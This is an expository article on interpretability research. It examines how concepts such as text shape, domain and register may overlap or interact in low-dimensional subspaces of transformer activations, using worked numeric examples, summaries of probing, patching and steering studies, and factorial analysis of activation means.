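# Whether concepts are entangled within low-dimensional informative subspaces of transformer activations

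## What would it mean for concepts to be entangled?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, which its layers revise one after another. Many concepts that people can name, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or whether a chat model is about to refuse a request, correspond to regular patterns in these numbers. Researchers call concepts "entangled" when their patterns seem mixed together, but they use the word in several senses, and a model's concepts can be entangled in one sense but not in another.

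### Vectors, directions and subspaces

The residual stream is the vector, or list of numbers, at a token position. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a small network (the MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In a toy stream of three numbers, a token might start at (1, 0, 2). The attention block adds (0, 3, −1), the MLP adds (1, 0, 0), and the result is (2, 3, 1). An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and position for one input. Real activations are longer, with 4,096 entries in Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, two mid-sized open models (Guda, 2026, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer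 Residual Streams*).

A direction is a vector of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its dot product with the activation, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, which is how far the activation extends in that direction. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. The first two axes of the toy stream span a two-dimensional subspace, and the projection of (2, 3, 1) onto it is (2, 3, 0). The projection keeps 13 of the activation's 14 units of squared length, so this subspace is informative if judged by length. Other criteria, or other ways of choosing a subspace, can give different answers.

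Much work on these models assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction and that an activation's dot product with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this "linear representation hypothesis" as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao et al., 2024) reports an exception in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which represent the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so a concept may occupy a small subspace of its own.

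The evidence repeatedly uses probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers a model partway through "The keys on the table ...". If the reading along some direction exceeds a threshold whenever the subject is plural, that direction probes grammatical number. With a threshold of 3, the toy reading of 3.6 would count as plural. Steering changes the activation during a run. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the toy activation raises the reading to 5.6, and the vector steers towards the plural if the model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A direction that works as a probe may not work for steering. Levine notes that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept, and that only an intervention shows that the network uses the direction.

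A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which often has four to eight times as many directions as the stream has dimensions. Suppose the dictionary contains the three axes and also (0.6, 0.8, 0). The autoencoder can then represent the activation (3, 4, 0) using two axes, with strengths 3 and 4, or using only (0.6, 0.8, 0), with strength 5. Training penalises the total strength, so it favours the single direction, which has a total of 5 instead of 7.

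Dictionaries of that size presuppose superposition, the storage of more features than a space has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature picks up interference from others active at the same time. Levine illustrates this with five directions spread evenly in a plane. When two neighbours are both active at strength 1, the reading along either is 1.31 rather than 1. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since sparse autoencoders can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

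### Shape, domain and register

The concepts of most interest here are three broad properties of a text: its shape (such as a list, a question or a story), its domain (the subject matter) and its register (how formal or casual the language is). The rewrites below start from a formal list of legal duties and change one property each time.

| Change | Message |
|---|---|
| None | The tenant shall: (1) pay the rent on the first day of each month; (2) keep the premises in good repair; (3) give sixty days' written notice before vacating. |
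| Register: casual | What you've got to do as a tenant: 1. Pay the rent on the 1st. 2. Don't wreck the place. 3. Drop us a note two months before you move out. |
| Domain: cooking | The cook shall: (1) rinse the lentils in three changes of water; (2) simmer them for forty minutes; (3) add salt only at the end. |
| Shape: question | Is the tenant obliged to pay the rent on the first day of each month, to keep the premises in good repair and to give sixty days' written notice before vacating? |

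"Shall" marks formality, but it is also associated with contracts and seldom appears in recipes, so a recipe that uses it sounds slightly absurd. Whether a model's activations mix formality with subject matter in the same way is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what one measures.

### Four claims that share a name

One claim is geometric, that the directions for two concepts overlap. This can be tested by projecting the direction for domain onto the subspace for register and measuring the fraction of its squared length that remains. For two single directions, this fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between them. A fraction well above the chance level is evidence for overlap, and one near that level is evidence against it. Finding neurons that respond to several concepts doesn't show whether the directions overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi,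 Li and colleagues (2026) take two features that lie on separate axes and rotate them together by 45 degrees. Every neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles.

The figure also depends on how one measures angles. Earlier work derived an alternative to the ordinary dot product, called the "causal inner product", from the matrix that turns activations into next-token scores. In theory, concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal under it, so two directions may overlap by one measure and not by the other. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested the causal inner product on 17 models, using it to carry concepts from one language to another. It beat plain alignment in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, while a version with randomised directions did so in 51.0 per cent. This was only one application, but the result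 gives little reason to abandon the ordinary dot product as a default.

A different claim is that concepts interact, meaning that their combination adds something to the activation beyond what each concept contributes alone. This can be tested by measuring how the activation changes when a legal message goes from formal to casual, and comparing that with the same change in a cooking message. If the two changes differ by more than noise, the effect of register depends on the domain; otherwise, the concepts add. Factorial experiments extend this comparison to many values of each concept at once.

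"Entangled" can also mean that two concepts are correlated in the data. If 90 per cent of the legal texts in a collection are formal and 30 per cent of the cooking texts are, domain and register are correlated there. If 60 per cent of both are formal, the two are uncorrelated. Counting the texts is enough to check this, without a model. Engels and colleagues apply a similar criterion to the activations that texts produce. They call a feature separable if some rotation splits it into two parts whose joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). A model's representation of places, for example, might separate into latitude and longitude. Whether a feature is separable still depends on which texts are used.

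The last claim is that intervening on one concept changes the others. To test this, a researcher could push the activation towards casual language and measure whether the output also becomes less about law. An intervention is selective if it changes only its target concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, score selectivity as the size of the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on all the other concepts.

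### How the claims come apart

Suppose "legal" adds (1, 0) to an activation, "formal" adds (0.6, 0.8), and casual cooking text sits at (0, 0). The two directions overlap substantially, with a squared cosine of 0.36. Their effects still add exactly, so formal legal text sits at (1.6, 0.8), and going from casual to formal adds the same vector in both domains. However, projecting onto (1, 0) to measure "legal" gives formal cooking text a score of 0.6 because of the overlap. Shi and colleagues separate any such score into signal and cross-talk. Here, weights of (1, −0.75) remove the cross-talk, giving exactly 1 for both legal texts and 0 for both cooking texts.

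That remedy no longer works when concepts outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues place three concept directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When all three concepts are present in equal strength, the sum is zero, the same activation as when none is present. Although the code is perfectly additive, no readout of any kind can distinguish the two cases.

Two concepts can also interact without any overlap between their average effects. Suppose formal legal text has the activation (1, 1, 1), casual legal text (1, −1, −1), formal cooking text (−1, 1, −1) and casual cooking text (−1, −1, 1). The step from cooking to law, averaged over register, is (2, 0, 0), and the step from casual to formal, averaged over domain, is (0, 2, 0). These average steps are at right angles, but the step from casual to formal is (0, 2, 2) in law and (0, 2, −2) in cooking, so the effect of register depends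 on the domain.

Correlated data can make concepts appear to overlap even when they don't overlap in the model. Suppose the model represents law as (1, 0) and formality as (0, 1), and we estimate the direction for law by the common method of subtracting the average cooking activation from the average legal one. If 90 per cent of the legal texts and 30 per cent of the cooking texts are formal, as above, the estimate is (1, 0.6), which has a squared cosine of 0.26 with formality. If the two sets of texts had equal shares of formal writing, the estimate would be (1, 0). Mueller and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied how often positive sentiment and scientific subject matter occurred together in the training data for probes. The probes kept their quality up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then degraded, although the language models did not change.

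Selectivity is the hardest property to infer from geometry, because an edit has to pass through every later layer before it reaches the output. Suppose domain and formality still lie on separate axes, and later layers compute a score for legal vocabulary as twice the domain value plus the formality value. Adding 3 to the formality value leaves the domain value unchanged but raises the legal score by 3. Adding 1 to the domain value raises the score by 2, and making both edits raises it by 5. The effects of the two edits add exactly, even though the formality edit is not selective.

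Mueller and colleagues found something similar in real models. They generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and steered Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B along the sparse-autoencoder feature that best matched each concept. They used a probe on the final layer to measure which concepts changed. Steering one concept often shifted several others, with mean selectivity between 0.25 and 0.84 depending on the model and the autoencoder. The denominator of selectivity sums many side effects, so a score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that any single side effect was larger than the effect on the target concept. But when they steered two features at once, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. The pattern of side effects changed little when they raised the correlation in the autoencoders' training data to 0.9.

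Mueller and colleagues describe feature pairs with additive effects as working in disjoint subspaces. Their test does not quite establish that, because the effects of edits along overlapping directions also add whenever the later computation is close to linear. For the features and range of steering strengths tested, it does rule out the explanation that steering one concept affects others because features interact.

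### Why a small subspace sharpens the question

In d dimensions, the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is 1/d on average, which is the overlap expected by chance. If we rotate the axes so that the fixed direction becomes the first axis, the squared cosine is the square of the random unit vector's first entry. The squares of all d entries sum to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so that average is 1/d.

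Two random directions in d dimensions have an expected squared cosine of 1/d. For d = 4,096 this is about 0.00024, and the typical angle is about 89 degrees. For d = 10 it is 0.1, the typical angle is about 72 degrees, and about 12 per cent of random pairs have a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value. Work on text embeddings uses the same baseline. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives it to decide which similarities are significant, and *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) gives about 0.0013 for 768 dimensions. A squared cosine of 0.1 between domain and register would be about 400 times the chance level in the full residual stream of Llama 8B, but equal to the chance level in a ten-dimensional subspace.

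In the full residual stream, two directions are likely to be nearly orthogonal by chance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that the number of almost-orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Finding two concepts nearly orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions is therefore weak evidence that training has kept them apart. In ten dimensions, at most ten directions can be mutually orthogonal, and several concepts are unlikely to be so by chance.

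A low-dimensional subspace also has limited room for interactions between concepts. Four shapes, four domains and three registers need 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 dimensions if their effects add and each varies freely. Giving each of the 48 combinations an arbitrary position could take up to 47 dimensions. A ten-dimensional subspace can therefore hold the additive effects without overlap, but it cannot hold all the interactions that 47 dimensions would allow.

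Subspaces this small do occur. Guda measured the high-variance directions closest to the one for the predicted next token and found about 4 to 11 effective dimensions per subspace in Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, on prompts with a one-token answer. The effective count discounts directions that carry little variance. Acharya and colleagues note that a few dimensions of transformer activations carry far more variance than the rest. Random directions drawn with the same uneven variance overlap by roughly one over the effective number of dimensions, which is more than 1/d. A study that compares its concepts with uniformly random directions can therefore report entanglement that is due only to the uneven variance.

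## How is a small informative subspace found?

Researchers must first decide what a small subspace should capture. Most work uses one of three criteria: how much activations vary across prompts, how closely they vary with a label or task, or how strongly they affect the output.

Suppose a model reads legal lists, legal stories, cooking lists and cooking stories, all equally often, and its activations have three entries. The first entry is 5 for lists and −5 for stories. The second and third entries are both 1 for legal texts and −1 for cooking texts. The score for the next token "tenant" is four times the third entry, and the second entry has no effect on any output. A search for a single direction then gives a different answer under each criterion.

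| Criterion | Direction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | (1, 0, 0) | Holds 25 of the 27 units of variance but nothing about domain |
| Covariance with domain | (0, 0.71, 0.71) | Includes the second entry, which has no effect |
| Effect on the score for "tenant" | (0, 0, 1) | Omits shape, which may matter for other tokens |

### Variance across prompts

The standard method is principal component analysis (PCA). A researcher records the activations for many prompts, subtracts their average and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. To decide how many directions to keep, some studies use the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, the variances are 25, 2 and 0, so the ratio is 27²/(25² + 2²), or about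 1.2 effective dimensions.

PCA needs no labels and keeps the directions along which activations vary most across the prompts. It can't reveal a concept that is the same in every prompt, and it ranks a concept low if the concept changes the activations only slightly, even if later layers depend on it. Much of the variance may also come from incidental wording. Averaging over many wordings of the same content reduces that variance, but the researcher has to decide in advance which differences are only wording.

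Guda's decomposition combines PCA with an anchor in the output. Every token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, whose dot product with the final activation gives that token's score. Guda splits each activation into four parts at right angles to one another:

- P is the projection onto the unembedding vector of the token that the model goes on to predict.
- D is the projection of what remains onto its main principal components across prompts.
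- S repeats the PCA on what remains after removing P and D.
- F is everything else, which is over 99 per cent of the dimensions in nearly every model.

Guda applied this to eighteen models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. The most constrained prompts were 14 questions with one-token answers, each in 16 wordings that crossed four factors such as paraphrase and output format. The low counts in Llama 8B and Mistral 7B were typical. Across the ten instruction-tuned models, D averaged 4.0 effective dimensions and S averaged 10.5, so P, D and S together came to fewer than 20. Neither figure grew with the width of the residual stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. But on 96 open-ended story openings, D averaged 13.6 effective dimensions and reached 23.4 in one model. The small size is therefore partly due to the prompts, since a few directions are enough to capture the differences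 between prompts that vary in few ways.

A part's rank by variance is also a poor guide to which concept it holds. D separated the questions more sharply than S did, and in the instruction-tuned models, paraphrasing a question hardly changed D, although Guda describes D as tracking surface form and S as encoding which question the prompt asks.

The predicted token's direction lay 84 to 87 degrees from the main variance axes, averaged over layers. An axis at 84 degrees captures about 1 per cent of the direction's squared length, so PCA alone would miss almost all of it. Guda suggests that models keep high-variance activity away from the readout. The angles are weak evidence for this, because random directions in such a large space are nearly orthogonal anyway. Guda also did not repeat the decomposition with a random direction or another token as the anchor, so we don't know how much of the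 structure depends on the predicted token.

F has little variance per dimension and aligns only weakly with the predicted token, but the models' outputs depended on it. Guda scrambled F in an early layer by shuffling its coordinates and flipping their signs at random, which keeps its length but destroys its direction. This shifted the next-token probabilities 50 to 1,000 times as much as one-off edits to D or S did. On the most varied prompts, scrambling F left only 6.1 per cent of generated texts unchanged, while halving its length without changing its direction left 38.8 per cent unchanged. These effects come from thousands of dimensions together, and D and S matter more per dimension.

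Running PCA on a different source of variation gives another subspace. Guda also ran PCA on how F changes from token to token during generation, then rotated the resulting directions (64 in most models) at every step. The output broke down in 92.3 per cent of cases, compared with 6.1 per cent for rotating D and 4.0 per cent for rotating S. All of those directions lie outside D and S, so an analysis that kept only the main variance across prompts would have discarded them.

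### Covariance with a task

A label or task determines which differences the method looks for. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used this approach to study how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as country to capital, followed by a new case to complete. They used 34 relations with 90 test cases each.

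Tang and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token in layer 30 of 32 and paired it with the unembedding vector of the correct answer's first token. For n prompts, let H be the matrix of activations and Y the matrix of answer vectors, with one row per prompt. The matrix C = HᵀY/n measures how each activation coordinate varies with each answer coordinate. A singular value decomposition of C ranks the activation directions by how strongly they vary with the answers. Tang and colleagues kept the fewest directions that accounted for 98 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values, which was between 68 and 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. The number of directions depends on that threshold, but it changed little when they varied the number of examples in the prompt.

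The researchers tested whether the model uses these directions by patching, which means copying part of an activation from one run into another. They spoiled the examples in a prompt, for instance by shuffling the answers, and then copied in activations from the intact prompt. Without patching, accuracy was 66.0 per cent on intact prompts and 40.0 per cent on spoiled ones. Copying the full state raised accuracy on the spoiled prompts to 65.5 per cent. Copying only a 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5 per cent, which recovers 78.8 per cent of the gap between spoiled and intact prompts. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0 per cent.

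They also swapped relations. For an entity that appears in two relations, they copied the activation from a run on one relation into a run on the other and measured how often the model's answer then fitted the copied relation. In Llama-3-8B, swapping the full state succeeded in 76.0 per cent of cases in one direction and 64.0 per cent in the other, while swapping the complement had little effect. In a comparison with controls, swapping the learned subspace succeeded in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same rank, 3.3 per cent for one estimated from an unrelated task, and 2.5 per cent without any edit. Swaps in Qwen2.5-7B, and between French and Spanish as the output language in Llama-3-8B, gave a similar pattern.

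| Swap | Rank of subspace | Full state | Subspace only | Complement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, relation 1 to relation 2 | 45 | 69.0% | 59.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen, relation 2 to relation 1 | 45 | 61.0% | 56.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama, French to Spanish | 92 | 72.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama, Spanish to French | 92 | 72.0% | 65.3% | 0.0% |

These results show that a small subspace carries much of the information that determines the answer. They are weaker evidence that it carries the relation as a concept. The method finds directions that vary with the answer tokens, and it searches near the end of the network, where the model may already have computed the answer. Copying the subspace may therefore transfer the answer "Paris" as much as the relation "name the capital".

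The complement also contains useful information. In another test, Tang and colleagues took the change that twelve examples make to the activation and added parts of it to a run without examples. The part in the complement gave 58 per cent accuracy, compared with about 66 per cent for the part in the subspace and 75 per cent for the full prompt.

In their patching test, Tang and colleagues replaced the complement with one from another working run, which had no effect. Guda scrambled F, which destroyed its structure and did a lot of damage. These results are compatible because a model can depend on a part of its activation that hardly differs between two prompts in any way that matters for the answer.

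Tang and colleagues also measure "inter-task entanglement". They project the activations for the same subject under two relations onto the subspace, compute the cosine similarity of the two projections, and average it over subjects and pairs of relations. The average is high in early layers and falls with depth, while the share of the activation's length that lies in the subspace grows.

This use of "entanglement" differs from both overlap and interaction. The cosine compares whole projected activations, including anything they have in common. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first component, even though the difference between them is at right angles to it. The fall in cosine with depth shows that the relation accounts for more of the projected activation in later layers, and the shared subject for less. It does not show whether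 the directions for different relations overlap, or whether a relation's effect depends on the subject.

### Effect on later words

Choosing directions by their effect on the output excludes those that only correlate with an answer. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such a method. For each layer, the researchers computed the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which small changes in the activation change the final-layer activation at the same position and later ones. They averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts, then multiplied the average by the matrix of unembedding vectors. For each token in the vocabulary, this gives the direction in which changing the activation most increases that token's score, on average, at the same position or later ones.

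These directions can be active for concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers. Swapping the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to 6.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the token directions don't define a small linear subspace. In the middle layers they span most of the stream, so projecting onto their span would remove little. But only about 25 of them are active at a typical position. The researchers therefore define the "J-space" as the set of all sums of at most k of these directions with non-negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25.

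A sparse set like this isn't a linear subspace. Suppose k is 1 and the only token directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The J-space contains both directions but not their sum (1, 1) or the point (−1, 0), which a linear subspace containing them would include. No single projection splits every activation into a J-space part and a remainder, so to measure overlap, the researchers have to search for the best sparse combination for each activation. The directions it uses can differ between activations.

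In experiments on the J-space, variance was a poor guide to which part of an activation drove the model's answer. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of an activation's variance. The researchers extracted vectors for named concepts and split each into a J-space part, with 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and tried to change its answer to another item by swapping one part or the other. Swaps along the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swaps along the remainder, scaled to the same size.

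Selecting directions by their effect can also miss information, because the result depends on which effects are counted. Sonnet 4.5 could name the language of a passage, name an author who wrote in that language, or continue the text. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the stated language and the author changed to match, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The information it used to continue the text was evidently elsewhere. The method is also limited to concepts with single-token names. And because it averages over contexts, a direction that raises a token's score in half of them and lowers it equally in the rest would appear to have no effect.

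### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

A successful patch can still identify the wrong subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output. The third copies the input and determines the output.

Suppose the output is twice the second unit plus the third. An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching from the second run into the first along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) adds the part of their difference that lies along that direction. The difference is (4, 0, 4), and the part along the direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and its output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this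 output by activating the second unit, which the network never uses, even though it appears to have found where the network stores the input.

The same effect can occur in a language model. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should score "Mary" above "John". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one direction in an MLP reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP widened it by 8 per cent.

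One check removes the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patches along the rest. If this had nearly the same effect as the original patch, that would be evidence against the illusion. In the example, only the second unit remains, and it is zero in both runs, so the patch does nothing. Another check compares how much the two parts vary across inputs. In the example, the first unit ranges from 1 to 5 and the second stays constant.

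Comparing the patch with one on the full state is useful but not conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction the 2023 work later validated also had a larger effect than a full-state patch. Limiting the size of the edit doesn't help, because the edit is a natural difference projected onto a direction, and projection can never make it longer. In the example, the edit has length 2.8 and the natural difference has length 5.7.

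Patching can also mislead when the pathway it affects is active. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes two units that vary together and always cancel in the output. Patching only one of them changes the output, though the pair never does so naturally. Both units vary, so comparing their spread would not reveal the problem. According to the paper, exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models.

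*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also reduces the risk by patching in the residual stream, as the 2023 work recommends, and by choosing subspaces whose contents depend on one another as little as possible. The misleading direction in the example fails this second condition. The readings along (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) are identical for every input, so each completely determines the other.

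A dormant pathway is most likely to mislead when an algorithm searches directly for the direction with the largest patching effect, since PCA and covariance give no weight to a unit that never varies. Tang and colleagues used covariance to find their subspace, which lies in the residual stream and has a smaller effect than the full state, so a dormant pathway probably doesn't explain their results.

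Researchers disagree about how common the illusion is in practice and whether such effects are always meaningless. For a fairer test of detection methods, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds dormant pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so researchers know in advance which interventions are misleading.

Random subspaces test whether any edit of the same rank would have worked, but edits of the same rank can differ in size. On average, a random 73-dimensional subspace keeps 73/4,096 of the squared length of the difference between two activations, or about 13 per cent of its length. The random control in Llama-3-8B was therefore a much smaller edit than the full swap, and probably smaller than the edit in the learned subspace. The complement of the learned subspace is a more demanding comparison, because editing it had little effect even though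 it covers 98 per cent of the dimensions.

Guda's random control has a similar weakness. Rotating D throughout generation changed the kind of response in 42.3 per cent of outputs, compared with 1.5 per cent for twelve random directions. One such change was from continuing a text to commenting on it. Activations vary far more along D than along random directions, so rotating D also moves the activation further. Anthropic's comparison of the J-space part with the remainder avoids this problem by making both edits the same size.

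### The same concepts in different subspaces

The criterion used to choose the subspace can change whether two concepts seem to overlap. Suppose that going from cooking to law moves the activation by (6, 2, 0) and going from casual to formal moves it by (6, 0, 2). If the two concepts vary independently and equally often, the first principal component is proportional to (6, 1, 1) and holds 95 per cent of the variance. Both changes look identical in this component because they have the same projection onto it. If later layers use only the second and third entries, the parts of the changes that affect the output are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles.

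The reverse can also happen. Changes of (6, 0, 2) and (0, 6, 2) are nearly orthogonal, with a squared cosine of 0.01, and the two-dimensional subspace that holds all their variance preserves the angle between them. But if the output depends only on the third entry, the two changes have the same effect on it.

Tang and colleagues give a real example of concepts that separate in a task-related subspace. They combined each of five relations with three prompt formats (symbols, questions and full sentences) and measured how well the activations clustered by relation and by format. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

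| Space | Clustering by relation | Clustering by format |
|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| Learned subspace | 0.411 | −0.007 |
| Complement | 0.022 | 0.173 |

In the full stream, relation and format are about equally visible and neither forms clear clusters. In the learned subspace, the activations group by relation and not at all by format. This is partly a result of the method, since directions that vary with the answers will tend to leave out a format that doesn't affect the answers. But the relation also almost disappears from the complement, where it could have been just as visible. Someone studying only the full stream could therefore reasonably describe task and format as mixed together, even though they are well separated in the learned subspace of the same model.

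## How does a factorial experiment test for entanglement?

When concepts are correlated in a collection of texts, the estimated direction for one concept partly reflects the others. A factorial experiment avoids this by including every combination of the concepts' values equally often. It gives separate estimates of what each concept adds to the activation and what their combinations add beyond their separate effects, either in the full residual stream or in any chosen subspace.

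### Eight kinds of text

The smallest design for shape, domain and register uses two values of each. Let s be +1 for a list and −1 for a story, d be +1 for law and −1 for cooking, and r be +1 for formal and −1 for casual language. A researcher writes the same number of texts for each of the eight combinations, or cells, from formal legal lists to casual cooking stories. The model reads every text, and the researcher records the activation at one layer and position and averages it within each cell. The eight cell means have the form

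h = μ + sS + dD + rR + sd·I_SD + sr·I_SR + dr·I_DR + sdr·I_SDR

Here μ is the average of all eight cells, S, D and R are the main effects, and the four I terms are interactions. Each term is the average of the eight cell means after each is multiplied by the sign in front of that term. For S the sign is s, so S is half the difference between the average list and the average story. For I_SD the sign is s × d, which is +1 for legal lists and cooking stories and −1 for legal stories and cooking lists. I_SD is zero if going from story to list changes the activation by the same vector in both domains, averaged over register. I_SDR is zero if the interaction between shape and domain is the same in formal and casual texts.

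The formula fits any eight vectors exactly, because it has as many terms as there are cells. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the general version, functional analysis of variance, to prompts that combine three months of the year in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. With more than two values per concept, the main effect of a value is the average of all cells with that value, minus the overall average. The interaction of a pair of values is the average of all cells with that pair, minus the overall average and both values' main effects. Higher-order interactions are calculated the same way.

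The sign patterns are uncorrelated with one another across the eight cells, so the squared lengths of the terms add up. The average squared distance of the cell means from μ equals ‖S‖² + ‖D‖² + ‖R‖² plus the squared lengths of the four interactions. The interaction share is the fraction of this total that comes from the interactions. For two concepts A and B, it is

‖I‖² / (‖A‖² + ‖B‖² + ‖I‖²)

*Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) uses this ratio, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses an equivalent one to check whether an additive description is accurate.

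The design makes the sign patterns uncorrelated, whatever the model does. The vectors S and D may still overlap, so a researcher has to compute their squared cosine, (S·D)² / (‖S‖²‖D‖²), separately. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also measures how much an interaction overlaps with the main effects. It projects the interaction onto the smallest subspace that contains both main effects, then compares the fraction that remains with the results for 200 random subspaces of the same rank.

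Interactions can also be defined relative to a baseline cell, which gives a different quantity. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varies the format, persona and urgency of coding prompts. It predicts the score for all three changes together by adding their separate effects to the baseline score, and defines the three-way interaction as the actual score minus this prediction. With two values per factor, this difference equals 4(I_SD + I_SR + I_DR − I_SDR) in the notation above. The difference is a reasonable test of whether the effects add, but it mixes the three-way interaction with all the pairwise ones.

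### Limits that the design imposes

After subtracting μ, the eight cell means span at most seven dimensions, one for each remaining term. Finding that seven dimensions hold all the differences between the cells therefore reveals nothing about the model. With only two values, each concept also has just one main-effect direction, so the circle for days of the week would look like a line if the prompts mentioned only Monday and Thursday. Using more values per concept raises both limits.

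The analysis itself can limit how many dimensions each part has. Guda capped D, the high-variance part closest to the prediction, at 12 dimensions and S, the next part, at 16. On the open-ended prompts, both D and S reached their caps in all ten instruction-tuned models.

The effects of three two-valued concepts can span up to seven dimensions but need only three if they are purely additive, so the number of dimensions is informative even below the maximum. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), researchers trained small transformers on artificial sequences and correctly predicted how many dimensions the activations would use.

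The chance level for overlap also depends on the choice of space. It is 1/7 in the seven dimensions of the centred cell means and far lower in the full stream. S and D already lie in the smaller space, so projecting onto it doesn't change their overlap. The full stream is the better baseline for testing whether two concepts share a direction at all, and the smaller space is better for testing whether they are closer together than arbitrary directions that distinguish these texts.

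### A worked example in the plane

The following numbers are invented. Suppose every text has the same register and the activation has only two entries, with μ = (0, 0). The cell means are:

| | Law (d = +1) | Cooking (d = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| List (s = +1) | (4, 3) | (2, −3) |
| Story (s = −1) | (−2, 1) | (−4, −1) |

The average list is (3, 0) and the average story is (−3, 0), so S = (3, 0). The average legal text is (1, 2) and the average cooking text is (−1, −2), so D = (1, 2). For the interaction, legal lists and cooking stories average (0, 1), while cooking lists and legal stories average (0, −1), so I = (0, 1). As a check, the legal list should be S + D + I, which is (4, 3).

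The squared lengths are 9 for S, 5 for D and 1 for I, so the interaction share is 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. The overlap between S and D is 0.2, because 1 of D's squared length of 5 lies along S. Removing the S direction from every activation would leave D as (0, 2) and reduce its squared length by a fifth.

S and D span the whole plane, so the interaction must lie in their span. Its overlap with the main effects is therefore 1, which is also the chance level.

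### The right edit depends on the context

To turn a story into a list without changing its domain, the activation has to move from one cell mean to another:

h(+1, d) − h(−1, d) = 2(S + dI)

The edit from story to list is (6, 2) in law and (6, −2) in cooking. A researcher who subtracts the average story from the average list gets 2S, or (6, 0), for both. Adding (6, 0) to the legal story at (−2, 1) gives (4, 1), but the legal list is at (4, 3). The error has a length of 2, which is about 32 per cent of the correct edit's length of about 6.3, even though the interaction share is under 7 per cent. Using the cooking edit in law would double the error.

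The error looks much larger than the share partly because the share compares squared lengths. The share's denominator also includes D, which has nothing to do with changing shape. With three concepts, the correct edit for shape is

2(S + d·I_SD + r·I_SR + dr·I_SDR)

I_DR doesn't appear, because it is the same before and after the change. Let J be the sum of the squared lengths of the three interactions that do appear. The average squared error of the edit 2S, divided by the average squared length of the correct edit, is J / (‖S‖² + J). In the example this ratio is 1/10, and its square root is about 32 per cent.

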